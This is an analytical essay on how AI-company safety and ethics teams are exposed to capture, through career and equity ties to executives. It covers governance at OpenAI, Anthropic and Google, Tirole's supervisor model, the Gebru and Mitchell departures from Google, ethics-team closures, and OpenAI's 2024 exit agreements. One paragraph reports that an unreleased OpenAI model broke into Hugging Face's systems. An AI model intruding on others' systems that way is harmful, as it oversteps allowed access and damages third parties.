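# Career incentives, staffing and capture of safety teams in AI labs

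## How a safety team depends on the people it checks

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety units, teams that check whether the company's own models are dangerous and recommend changes or delay when they are. Before 2023 these were usually responsible-AI teams, which dealt mainly with bias, fairness and social harm. The larger companies have since built units that look at more severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems.

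Members of a safety team test models, often before anyone outside the company has seen them. They write up the results in risk reports and advise on whether a model is fit for release and with what safeguards. But they are also employees, and the executives who want the model released decide, directly or through managers, their pay and promotions, the size of their team, and whether they keep their jobs. Auditors, bank examiners and aircraft inspectors face versions of the same problem, and economists had a formal account of it decades before the first AI safety team existed.

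### Who decides on the findings

OpenAI's main advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and recommends what to do about a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership decides whether to reappoint them. The leadership also funds the safeguards and makes every final decision on release. It can decide without hearing from the group, because the group has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board sits above the leadership and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns.

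In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI promises to document why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations. The group need not agree with the result. Some of this may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying the Preparedness Framework on September 1 to a model that had crossed that framework's highest threshold for hacking ability.

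Anthropic's arrangement is similar in outline. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also a staff member, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose board members, normally see the report after that decision. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk. Since April 2026 the trust can also call for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) announced.

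Google has published less about who decides. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single paragraph on governance. That paragraph mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but doesn't name the person or body to whom issues are finally escalated. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the section as thin, which seems fair. Elsewhere, Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases.

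At OpenAI and Anthropic, where the rules name a decision-maker, safety staff advise and an executive decides. The boards can step in, but much of their information comes through the same executives.

### Four ties, and a fifth for the unit as a whole

Promotion is the most ordinary way a safety employee depends on leadership. An engineer can point to a shipped model at the annual review, but a tester's best work may be a finding that delayed a model by a month, or preventing an accident, and both are harder to show on a review form. The person who judges the value of that work reports, through a few levels of management, to the chief executive. Many technology companies also ask colleagues on other teams for comments, and these colleagues may include the people whose launch was delayed.

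Salary and bonus probably matter less. Companies rarely cut base pay, so the pressure comes from the size of the next raise or bonus, and a well-paid tester can tolerate a small one.

Equity involves much larger sums. AI companies pay their technical staff partly in shares that arrive in instalments, commonly over four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the instalments still to come, known as unvested equity. Companies often add a new grant each year, so staff can always have unvested equity to lose, and if the company's value multiplies, a grant from two years ago can be worth many times the holder's salary. In a private company, even vested shares are hard to sell. Staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organized sale of part of their holdings, and the company has a large say in when that happens and who may take part. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put even vested shares at risk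 for leavers who would not promise to refrain from criticizing the company.

Testers also have to consider their next job. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and their senior people tend to know one another, so a tester known for obstruction may have trouble getting hired elsewhere. The worse a tester's outside option (the best job they could get if they left), the more their current employer's goodwill matters. Under monopsony, where one employer hires nearly all the specialists, that option might be a job in another field. Hope of a future job can also sway checkers who have never worked for the company, a concern that motivates research on the revolving door between regulators and industry.

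Even a safety tester with no worries about money or career can do little without colleagues and computing power. Safety tests run on the same chips that the company wants for training and for paying customers, and its leaders decide how to divide them. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety goals need sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Leaders sometimes give safety work more resources. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was increasing the computing power it gives to the study of how its models reason. Leaders can also disband a unit. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Keeping a safety unit's budget small is perhaps the easiest way to put pressure on it, because leaders don't have to quarrel with anyone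 and nearly always have a respectable reason.

Anthropic's policy treats several of these ties as disqualifying in outside reviewers. A reviewer may have no financial interest in the company, and neither may anyone above them in their own organization. The reviewing team also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Employees write the first draft of the report, and any who hold Anthropic shares would fail the rule on financial interests.

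### Capture through money and capture through outlook

Capture occurs when a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Material capture works through the ties described above. The checker sees a problem but doesn't pursue it because it knows what it would lose by doing so.

Cultural capture requires no such calculation. James Kwak, an American legal scholar, described it in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a 2014 essay on bank regulators before the crisis. Kwak argues that regulators lean toward the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. A central bank supervisor who has the same degrees as the bankers, admires their cleverness and meets them at dinner may sincerely come to believe that complex derivatives are safe, without being offered a job.

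AI companies seem prone to this. Safety researchers and the people who train the models often come from the same graduate programs and believe that the technology will change the world. Many also believe that their own company should build it first. The most prestigious engineers tend to be those who make models more capable. Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers covers some personal ties (family, romance, a shared home) but not friendship or a common outlook, and it is hard to see how a written rule could cover those.

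In practice, the two forms of capture are hard to tell apart, and cultural capture is also hard to distinguish from a checker being persuaded by good arguments. A safety researcher who joins a company worried and is calmer two years later may have lost their independence or learned something. The distinction between the two forms still matters when choosing remedies, because separate pay does nothing about a shared outlook and moving people between posts does little about unvested shares.

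### The owner, the supervisor and the agent

The standard economic model of material capture comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). In the model, an agent does the productive work, an owner wants it done well but cannot see how the agent does it, and a supervisor can see this and reports to the owner.

Tirole gives the example of a workshop where a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer checks a sample and tells the owner how many faults it contained. If all payments are visible, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for faults as if the owner had counted them. Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Reported faults reduce the worker's pay, so the worker will gladly share some of that money with an engineer who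 reports fewer, and a flat wage no longer keeps the engineer honest. In this example, the owner learns nothing however much the engineer is paid, and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole notes that this total failure is specific to the example. An owner who can observe some result that tracks quality can tie the supervisor's pay to it and recover part of the information.

In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. To get a damaging fact reported, the owner must pay the supervisor more for reporting it than the agent can offer for hiding it. The agent will offer at most what the report would cost the agent. If that is $100,000 (an invented figure), a reward of $120,000 is enough to get the fact reported, but $80,000 is not.

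Most hidden rewards are not cash. Tirole draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in a state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency that foremen usually sided with their workers and told their own superiors very little. Long relationships help such coalitions last, because people need time to return favors. Tirole suggests this is one reason organizations use short postings and outside consultants, and move civil servants from place to place.

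In an AI company, the supervisor is the safety unit, the agent is the executive team with its product groups, and the owner is the board or, more loosely, the public. The fit is imperfect, and the differences mostly weaken oversight. In Tirole's model, the owner sets the supervisor's wage and the agent has to bribe in secret. In an AI company, the executives set the safety unit's pay, so a reward for silence can arrive as a normal raise, and the manager who grants it may not think of it as a reward. Boards usually don't offer a competing bonus for reporting bad news, and when a release is worth billions to the company, they couldn't match what the executives could offer. Practical remedies therefore try to limit what the executives can offer or take away.

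Silence is also easier in AI testing than in the workshop because a supervisor can agree not to run a test, which leaves no finding to conceal. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor whom the agent rewards for not monitoring in the first place. In the extended model, the owner can ignore this danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Serious tests of a frontier model are expensive and may not settle anything.

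The evidence also depends on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. A count of faulty pieces is either true or false, but when the finding is a judgment, a supervisor can lean a little toward the convenient answer without hiding any fact, and the owner cannot catch it later.

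### When a staff member objects

With no owner bidding for honesty, a safety employee who thinks a release is a mistake has to weigh the matter alone. A simple inequality captures the main considerations. The employee objects if

p × V > q × (E + F)

Here p is the chance that the objection changes the decision, and V is roughly how much of their own money the employee would give up to change it. q is the chance that they lose their job for objecting, E is their unvested equity, and F is the future pay they would lose by moving to their outside option.

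Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has $1.5 million in unvested shares. The tester earns $600,000 a year, could earn $400,000 elsewhere, and expects the gap to last three years, so F is $600,000. Objecting carries a 10 percent chance of losing the job and a 5 percent chance of changing the decision. The expected cost of objecting is 10 percent of the shares plus F, or $210,000. Objecting is worthwhile only if 5 percent of V, the value the tester places on changing the decision, exceeds $210,000, which means V must be above $4.2 million. A tester who cares about the outcome but values it at less than that stays quiet.

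| Invented case | Expected cost of objecting | Tester objects if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $210,000 | $4.2 million |
| Company's value triples, so E is $4.5 million | $510,000 | $10.2 million |
| All shares have vested, so E is zero | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| No other job available for three years, so F is $1.8 million | $330,000 | $6.6 million |
| Protection against retaliation cuts q to 2 percent | $42,000 | $840,000 |
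| Tester has the leaders' ear, so p is 20 percent | $210,000 | $1.05 million |

In the second row, the tester stands to lose more than twice as much by speaking up because the company did well, even though nobody has threatened the tester or changed a contract.

Shares have a second effect, separate from the fear of losing them. If the objection succeeds and the release slips, the share price may fall, and the tester's whole holding falls with it, vested shares included. Call the holding H and the fractional drop d. The inequality becomes

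p × (V − d × H) > q × (E + F)

With $4 million in shares and a 5 percent drop, a successful objection costs the tester $200,000, and the threshold in the starting case rises from $4.2 million to $4.4 million. (The sum counts some unvested shares twice when the tester wins the argument and also loses the job, but the error here is a few hundred dollars.) The increase is small, but protection against retaliation and full vesting, which reduce the other terms, do not remove it. Even with perfect job security, so that q is zero, the tester objects only if the change is worth more than $200,000 to them. For an early employee with $20 million in shares, facing a delay that would cut the price by a fifth, the figure is $4 million.

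Stock can also give testers a reason to object, since a tester who expects the model to cause a scandal protects the value of their own shares by objecting. Tirole describes a special case in which collusion does no damage because the owner cares only about a financial result and the supervisor bears all of it and does not mind the risk. Employee shares are a weaker version of that arrangement. They should help with harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers for the company. They help much less with harm that falls mostly on strangers, because the share price reflects little of that harm, and it is a large part of what safety units exist to prevent.

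The inequality is crude and probably understates how willing people are to object. Some employees value having objected even if it changes nothing, and that value does not shrink with p. The inequality also covers only open objections, which are rare. Most choices in a safety unit are smaller, such as whether to call a result "concerning" or "notable", or whether a test needs another week. The stakes of each choice are too small for anyone to calculate, but a slight, consistent bias across many of them could matter more than one dramatic refusal.

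### The case for keeping safety staff inside

A serious argument for accepting much of this dependence is that people who sit with a model's builders see the failed training runs and half-finished results, and hear about plans while they can still change. Outsiders tend to get involved late. Anthropic sends its Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, by which time the models may already be in use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may seek independent opinions, which form one part of the evidence under the company's framework.

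Insiders with standing are also more likely to be taken seriously. In the table, raising p from 5 to 20 percent lowers the threshold slightly more than vesting every share does. A colleague who helped fix the last three launches can say that the fourth is not ready and expect people to listen, and can usually propose a repair where an outsider could only object. Offering safety staff shares and a route to promotion also helps with recruitment, since many of the best testers would otherwise build products instead.

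Leaders sometimes accept a costly pause. Axios reported that in August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks after judging that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. It is unclear how much advice from safety staff contributed to these decisions, since the leadership had its own reasons to be careful after another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

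The argument's weak point is that leaders grant standing, and an employee may keep it by seldom objecting, so the person with the highest p can be the most reluctant to object. The daily contact that gives insiders their knowledge also builds the long relationships that, in Tirole's account, let coalitions hold together. In principle, though, a tester could have that knowledge without being paid by the company. A tester needs a desk in the building, the training logs and a place in the planning meetings, and the company can provide all of these without setting the tester's bonus. Secondment, in which another organization employs and pays the tester, is an attempt to arrange this, but colleagues may not talk as freely to someone who works for another organization.

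## Google, Twitter and Microsoft: responsible-AI teams dismissed and laid off, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Google's Ethical AI team had about as much standing as internal critics can hope for. Margaret Mitchell, who had come from Microsoft, formed the team in late 2017 to study the social harms of AI. Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018, a few months after she helped show that face-analysis services from IBM and Microsoft often got the gender of Black women wrong. The team had only about a dozen members and mainly did research, but it also changed products. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how a quiet conversation with an engineer helped remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies. The team also helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only for identifying public figures, whereas Microsoft and Amazon had for years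 sold theirs for almost any purpose.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, lost their jobs between December 2020 and February 2021. They had reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher whom they came to see as an ally. Bengio's superiors were Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Jeff Dean, the head of research. Both women had earlier complained to Dean about how their careers were being handled. Mitchell said she had missed raises and promotions because performance reviews described her as uncollaborative, and Gebru said that a less experienced man had joined at a higher level. After they complained, Gebru got a promotion and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. Dean was also one of the two people who later ruled on their research.

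### Who could stop a paper at Google

Google's researchers needed the company's approval before they submitted a paper to a journal or conference, and reviewers looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. In June 2020, according to employees, Google also began requiring anyone planning work on a "sensitive topic", including bias in Google's own services, to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams first. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes at least three papers whose authors came under pressure to present the company's technology more favorably. A senior manager told the researchers behind one paper, on software that recommends videos and articles, to take care to "strike a positive tone", and they removed every reference to Google products. They had raised concerns about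 disinformation and unfair results in the draft, but wrote in the published version that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.

Tirole's worker had to bribe the engineer in secret, but Google's managers had an official procedure for asking researchers to soften their findings.

Gebru had faced looser oversight at Microsoft than at Google. She was working in Microsoft's research division when she published the face-analysis study. The study criticized Microsoft's own product, and she had given her bosses little warning. A product manager asked her some questions, and the lab then put the press coverage on its homepage. Microsoft was known for keeping that division fairly separate from the business. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since language models were probably much closer to Google's main source of income than face analysis was to Microsoft's.

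### The order to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, the type of software that later powered ChatGPT. Two responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month she wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the two began a paper with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's students. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", gathered known problems, including the energy that training consumes and the biases in collections of web text too large for anyone to check. It reported no new experiments. One academic who read it found it "middle of the road".

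Gebru told Dean about the project in October, after he had given her a glowing annual review, and he replied that he would learn from reading the paper. She also told the communications department. Their accounts of what happened next differ, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both. Dean wrote that Google required two weeks for review, that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, and that someone approved it and the authors submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback, and that the public relations and policy staff, whom she had alerted before the writing began, had given her no feedback in two months. The accounts are compatible because they describe different checks. Reuters could not determine whether the paper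 went through the sensitive-topics review.

In late November, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting with a few hours' notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru recalls, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons.

On Thanksgiving Day, Bengio read Gebru a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru's notes, the unnamed critics thought the paper was too casual and too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems it described. Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply the next day, asking how she might revise the paper. On Monday, November 30, Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that the paper had been withdrawn or the Google employees'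 names removed from it.

Gebru sent two emails on December 1. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. The second went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab that housed the team. In it she accused the company of silencing marginalized voices and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results. She also wrote that managers who argue for hiring more women annoy other leaders, who then don't want to give them good ratings.

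Kacholia replied on the evening of December 2 that Google could not accept the conditions, and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than her email proposed because parts of the message to the women's list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google has maintained ever since that Gebru resigned, while Gebru has maintained that Google fired her. She had offered to leave at a later date, on a condition. Google instead ended her employment immediately and cited her conduct as the reason, which is hard to distinguish from dismissing her.

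The reason for stopping the paper is less clear. Dean said that he and Kacholia made the decision because the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Reviewers normally ask for a revision when citations are missing, and the conference later accepted the paper. Some employees suspected that the research had come too close to search and advertising. Others thought that rival responsible-AI groups inside Google resented it. Gebru also had a history of open conflict with colleagues and managers, and one researcher told Simonite that her behavior was far outside the norm. Google said it kept the feedback secret because managers feared she would spread it around the company. Simonite could not establish who first decided to stop the paper. Dean's October review had seemed to confirm Gebru's standing, but she lost it less than two months later.

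### Mitchell's dismissal and what Google changed

By December 4 more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outside supporters had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The totals later reached about 2,700 and 4,300. On December 16 the remaining members of the team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked for a more senior job for Gebru than the one she had lost, a public commitment from Google to academic integrity, and apologies from Dean and Kacholia, according to Fortune (2020), but Gebru did not return.

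Mitchell criticized the company in public and, according to Simonite's sources inside Google, wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. On January 20, 2021, Google locked her out of its network. The company told Fortune (2021) that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts. Google fired her on February 19. It said in a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) that it had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. In a tweet quoted in Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*, Mitchell wrote that Google was punishing her and the team for the trauma it had caused by firing Gebru. Her lawyers said the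 company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

Both accounts could be true. An employee can break a security rule while gathering evidence of discrimination, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic than against other employees. To show retaliation, an outsider would need Google's information on how it treated other employees who copied files on a similar scale.

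Google announced its reforms the day before it dismissed Mitchell, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had earlier shown interest in the paper, took charge of a new center combining the responsible-AI teams. Dean apologized for a lack of "sensitivity" in the handling of Gebru's exit and said that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Research managers promised staff a new paper-review procedure by July, and teams were already testing a questionnaire for assessing a project's risks, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021).

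Gebru had asked who was judging her work. A Google source told Simonite that under the new guidance, projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers would get clearer rules, but people with a commercial interest in the findings would have a larger formal role.

Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*) and went to Apple. A senior machine-learning researcher could easily move to another company. Specialists in AI ethics had worse options, especially those without a computer science doctorate, because jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less. Gebru raised money for her own independent research institute.

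### Twitter, Microsoft and Meta close their teams

Google had removed two people but continued its responsible-AI work. In late 2022, other companies began closing whole teams, usually as part of wider cuts, and without any public dispute over a particular finding.

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) group, led by Rumman Chowdhury, was working to make the company's algorithms fairer and easier to inspect. Layoffs began on the evening of November 3, and Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members of the group who had lost their jobs. At least one said that the whole team was gone, and VentureBeat reported the same ten days later. Neither outlet gave the group's size, so the safest estimate is that all or nearly all of its members were laid off. Reports at the time put the company-wide cut at around half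 the staff. Twitter then dismissed many of the contractors who tracked hateful posts (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022).

Chowdhury later said that many people misread the work of ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda". The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research center where she was a fellow, reproduced the remark from Wired. She was well placed to know how others saw the team, but her remark describes a general attitude and doesn't establish why Musk cut the team.

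Microsoft's case is better documented because someone recorded a meeting. Its ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and at its largest, in 2020, had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president for AI, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined because the pressures would remain the same, but said that the team was "evolving" and not going away, with more of its work passing to the product groups.

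Most members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. On March 6, 2023, about five months after the reorganization, the company told the remaining staff on a video call that it was eliminating the team. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that Montgomery assured staff their jobs were safe, which goes further than the words Platformer quotes.

The team had recently been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft products. In a memo on Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions, the team warned that users could copy a living artist's style by typing the artist's name. It suggested blocking such names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

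Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was spending more on responsible AI overall. Former members of the closed team said that product staff often couldn't tell how those rules applied to their work, and that the team's job had been to explain this. A company can keep its rules and the staff who write them, yet have fewer people to review products and raise objections before launch.

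Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. Montgomery had described a similar change as "evolving". Platformer's 2024 article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives lose enthusiasm for a team, underfund it, then dissolve it in a reorganization while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Advisers inside a product group may well hear about plans earlier, but they also report to the person who has to meet the launch date.

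### Comparing a team's loss with the layoff rate

Critics of these closures often point out that an ethics team lost everyone while the company lost only a fraction of its staff. The simplest way to measure this gap is to divide the share of the team that lost their jobs by the share of the company that did. Microsoft's layoffs in early 2023 affected 10,000 people, or roughly 5 percent of its workforce, and all seven or so remaining members of the ethics and society team, which gives a ratio of 20. Twitter cut 100 percent of its team and 50 percent of its workforce, which gives a ratio of 2.

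A team can lose at most all of its members, so the ratio cannot exceed 2 at a company that dismisses half its staff. Twitter's lower ratio therefore doesn't mean it treated its team ten times better.

The ratio also depends on the starting date. The seven people Microsoft laid off were 23 percent of the 30 who had worked on the team in 2020, which puts the ratio below 5. But a count of layoffs misses the transfers of October 2022, which accounted for most of the team's losses. It would also barely reflect Meta's dispersal, which worked mainly by moving people to other groups.

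Companies lay people off by closing projects, and everyone on a project goes together, so the loss of all seven people is not strong evidence that the company singled them out. If the company had instead picked people at random, with a 5 percent chance for each person, the chance of losing all seven would have been 0.05⁷, or about 1 in 1.3 billion.

Meta is a useful comparison because its November 2022 layoffs, which cut 13 percent of its workforce, also eliminated an entire research team. The team, called Probability, had 50 or so members working on statistical modeling, content ranking and chip design. By the same calculation, the chance of losing the whole team if employees were picked individually at random was about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, yet nobody suspects Meta of trying to silence the team. Such closures are much more likely if a company instead picks whole teams, each with a chance of closing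 equal to the company-wide layoff rate.

| Team that closed | Company-wide cut | Ratio | Chance if individuals are picked at random | Chance if whole teams are picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, META (10 people assumed) | About 50% | 2 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Microsoft, ethics and society (7 people) | About 5% | 20 | About 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 20 |
| Meta, Probability (50 people, not an ethics team) | 13% | 7.7 | Effectively zero | About 1 in 8 |

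Neither column is right, since companies choose some teams and some individuals, but the last is probably closer for small specialist groups.

Pooling several companies would help if the sample were fair. Suppose that each of three companies closed one in five of its small central teams (an invented figure). If closures were random, the chance that all three ethics teams were among them would be 1 in 125. However, reporters look for ethics teams that close, and a team that survives layoffs rarely makes the news. Fortune (2023) was already reporting in March of that year that technology companies were cutting back their ethics teams. If 30 companies had such teams and one in five closed, there would be six closures to report even if no company had singled out its ethics team.

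Even a fair sample would be weak evidence of motive. The layoff figures would be the same whether leaders closed an ethics team because it annoyed them, because it brought in no revenue, or because they sincerely thought product groups could do the work. Montgomery's recorded remarks are better evidence than these ratios. They show that pressure for speed drove the October reorganization, though they don't directly explain the closure in March. The team went from about 30 people to none, although nothing in the remarks suggests a wish to punish anyone.

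### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Most ethics staff never had a public dispute with their employer. Two interview studies give some idea of their ordinary working lives.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people. Many refused, some citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed would not let the interviewer record them.

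Colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and companies judged individuals on measures such as revenue or monthly users, so an engineer who paused to fix an ethical problem risked their own promotion. One former ethics worker said that no vice president would stand up for a team that got in the way of somebody's launch. An intern's job was to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw anyone manage to prove this. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations like his broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on because they had no formal authority.

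One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who spotted a problem just before or after a launch, and would then have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up, and many mentioned Gebru. Some staff coped by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help improve the product. This seems to have worked, but it can't help much with a problem that harms outsiders without making the product worse.

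Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) had found much of this before the dispute at Google. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, they interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 interviewees worked alone. Some volunteers didn't know how to present the work in a performance evaluation, and a common complaint was that evaluations ignored it. A few interviewees described better arrangements, in which the work was an explicit, paid part of the job. By the time the paper was submitted in October 2020, some interviewees had left their organizations.

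Rakova and colleagues also ran a conference workshop where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to veto a system, with no one able to overrule the veto and with protection for whistleblowers. Chowdhury, one of the paper's four authors, was then at the consulting firm Accenture and later ran the Twitter team that Musk's layoffs eliminated.

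Neither study can show how often objecting damages a career. Both recruited partly through referrals from earlier interviewees, and neither compared ethics staff with ordinary engineers, who also worry about reviews and reorganizations. The refusals in the 2023 study could bias it either way, since frightened employees may have stayed silent while aggrieved ones were keen to talk. The studies do show how the pressure reaches people. In most of these accounts, nobody threatens anyone. Employees see that the company doesn't measure their ethics work and conclude that it won't help their careers. Another result suggests that some of these teams had little role in product decisions. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own firm.

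### What became of the teams by 2026

Responsible-AI work continued at Google and Microsoft after 2023. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI teams closer to its products by transferring them from the research division to Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which in 2024 and 2025 published reports on its work. Twitter, renamed X, became part of Musk's AI company xAI in March 2025.

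By 2026, safety staff working on more severe risks had replaced bias specialists as the most prominent internal critics at AI companies. They were no harder to remove. OpenAI broke up a series of safety teams from 2024 onward and dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The safety staff did have more money at stake. Gebru and Mitchell worked at Google, whose shares were publicly traded, so they could sell any vested shares after leaving, while OpenAI's staff had to wait for a tender offer.

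## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024: equity in exchange for silence

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI with vested equity had to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing what they had already earned. The terms applied to all kinds of staff but mattered most for safety researchers, who knew things about OpenAI's models that few outsiders did. Some of these researchers left because they disagreed with how the company handled risk.

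### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit units. These were stakes in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, and entitled staff to a capped share of any future profits. According to a resignation letter from OpenAI (2024), units stopped vesting on the last day of work, which is normal. The unusual terms applied to units that had already vested.

OpenAI gave departing employees a general release, in which the signer gives up legal claims against a former employer. Companies often ask for one and offer severance pay in return. OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted from the first press report, these barred signers from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. In exchange, signers kept their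 vested units, which they thought they already owned.

OpenAI's documents allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another representative told a second employee that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was going "by the book". An employment lawyer in California told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

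Under the holding company's incorporation documents, leavers would lose their vested units if they did not sign the exit agreement within 60 days, and OpenAI could, at its sole discretion, cut the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a CNBC report that the company could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Former staff said that whenever they received units, they had to tell the US tax authority that the fair market value was $0, and they asked whether OpenAI could therefore take the units for nothing. The company answered that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity or forced anyone to sell it for $0.

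OpenAI had used these terms since 2019, and the secrecy clause probably helped them last. People who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to leave. Outsiders also could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had signed.

### Control over who could sell

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his units and wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Profit payments were years away at best, so a tender offer was the only realistic way to turn units into cash. By barring him from these sales, OpenAI could make his units nearly worthless to him and still truthfully say that it had never taken back vested equity.

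Former staff already had worse terms for selling their shares than current staff. OpenAI had held three rounds of share sales by June 2024, and CNBC (2024) found that former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, former staff could sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff.

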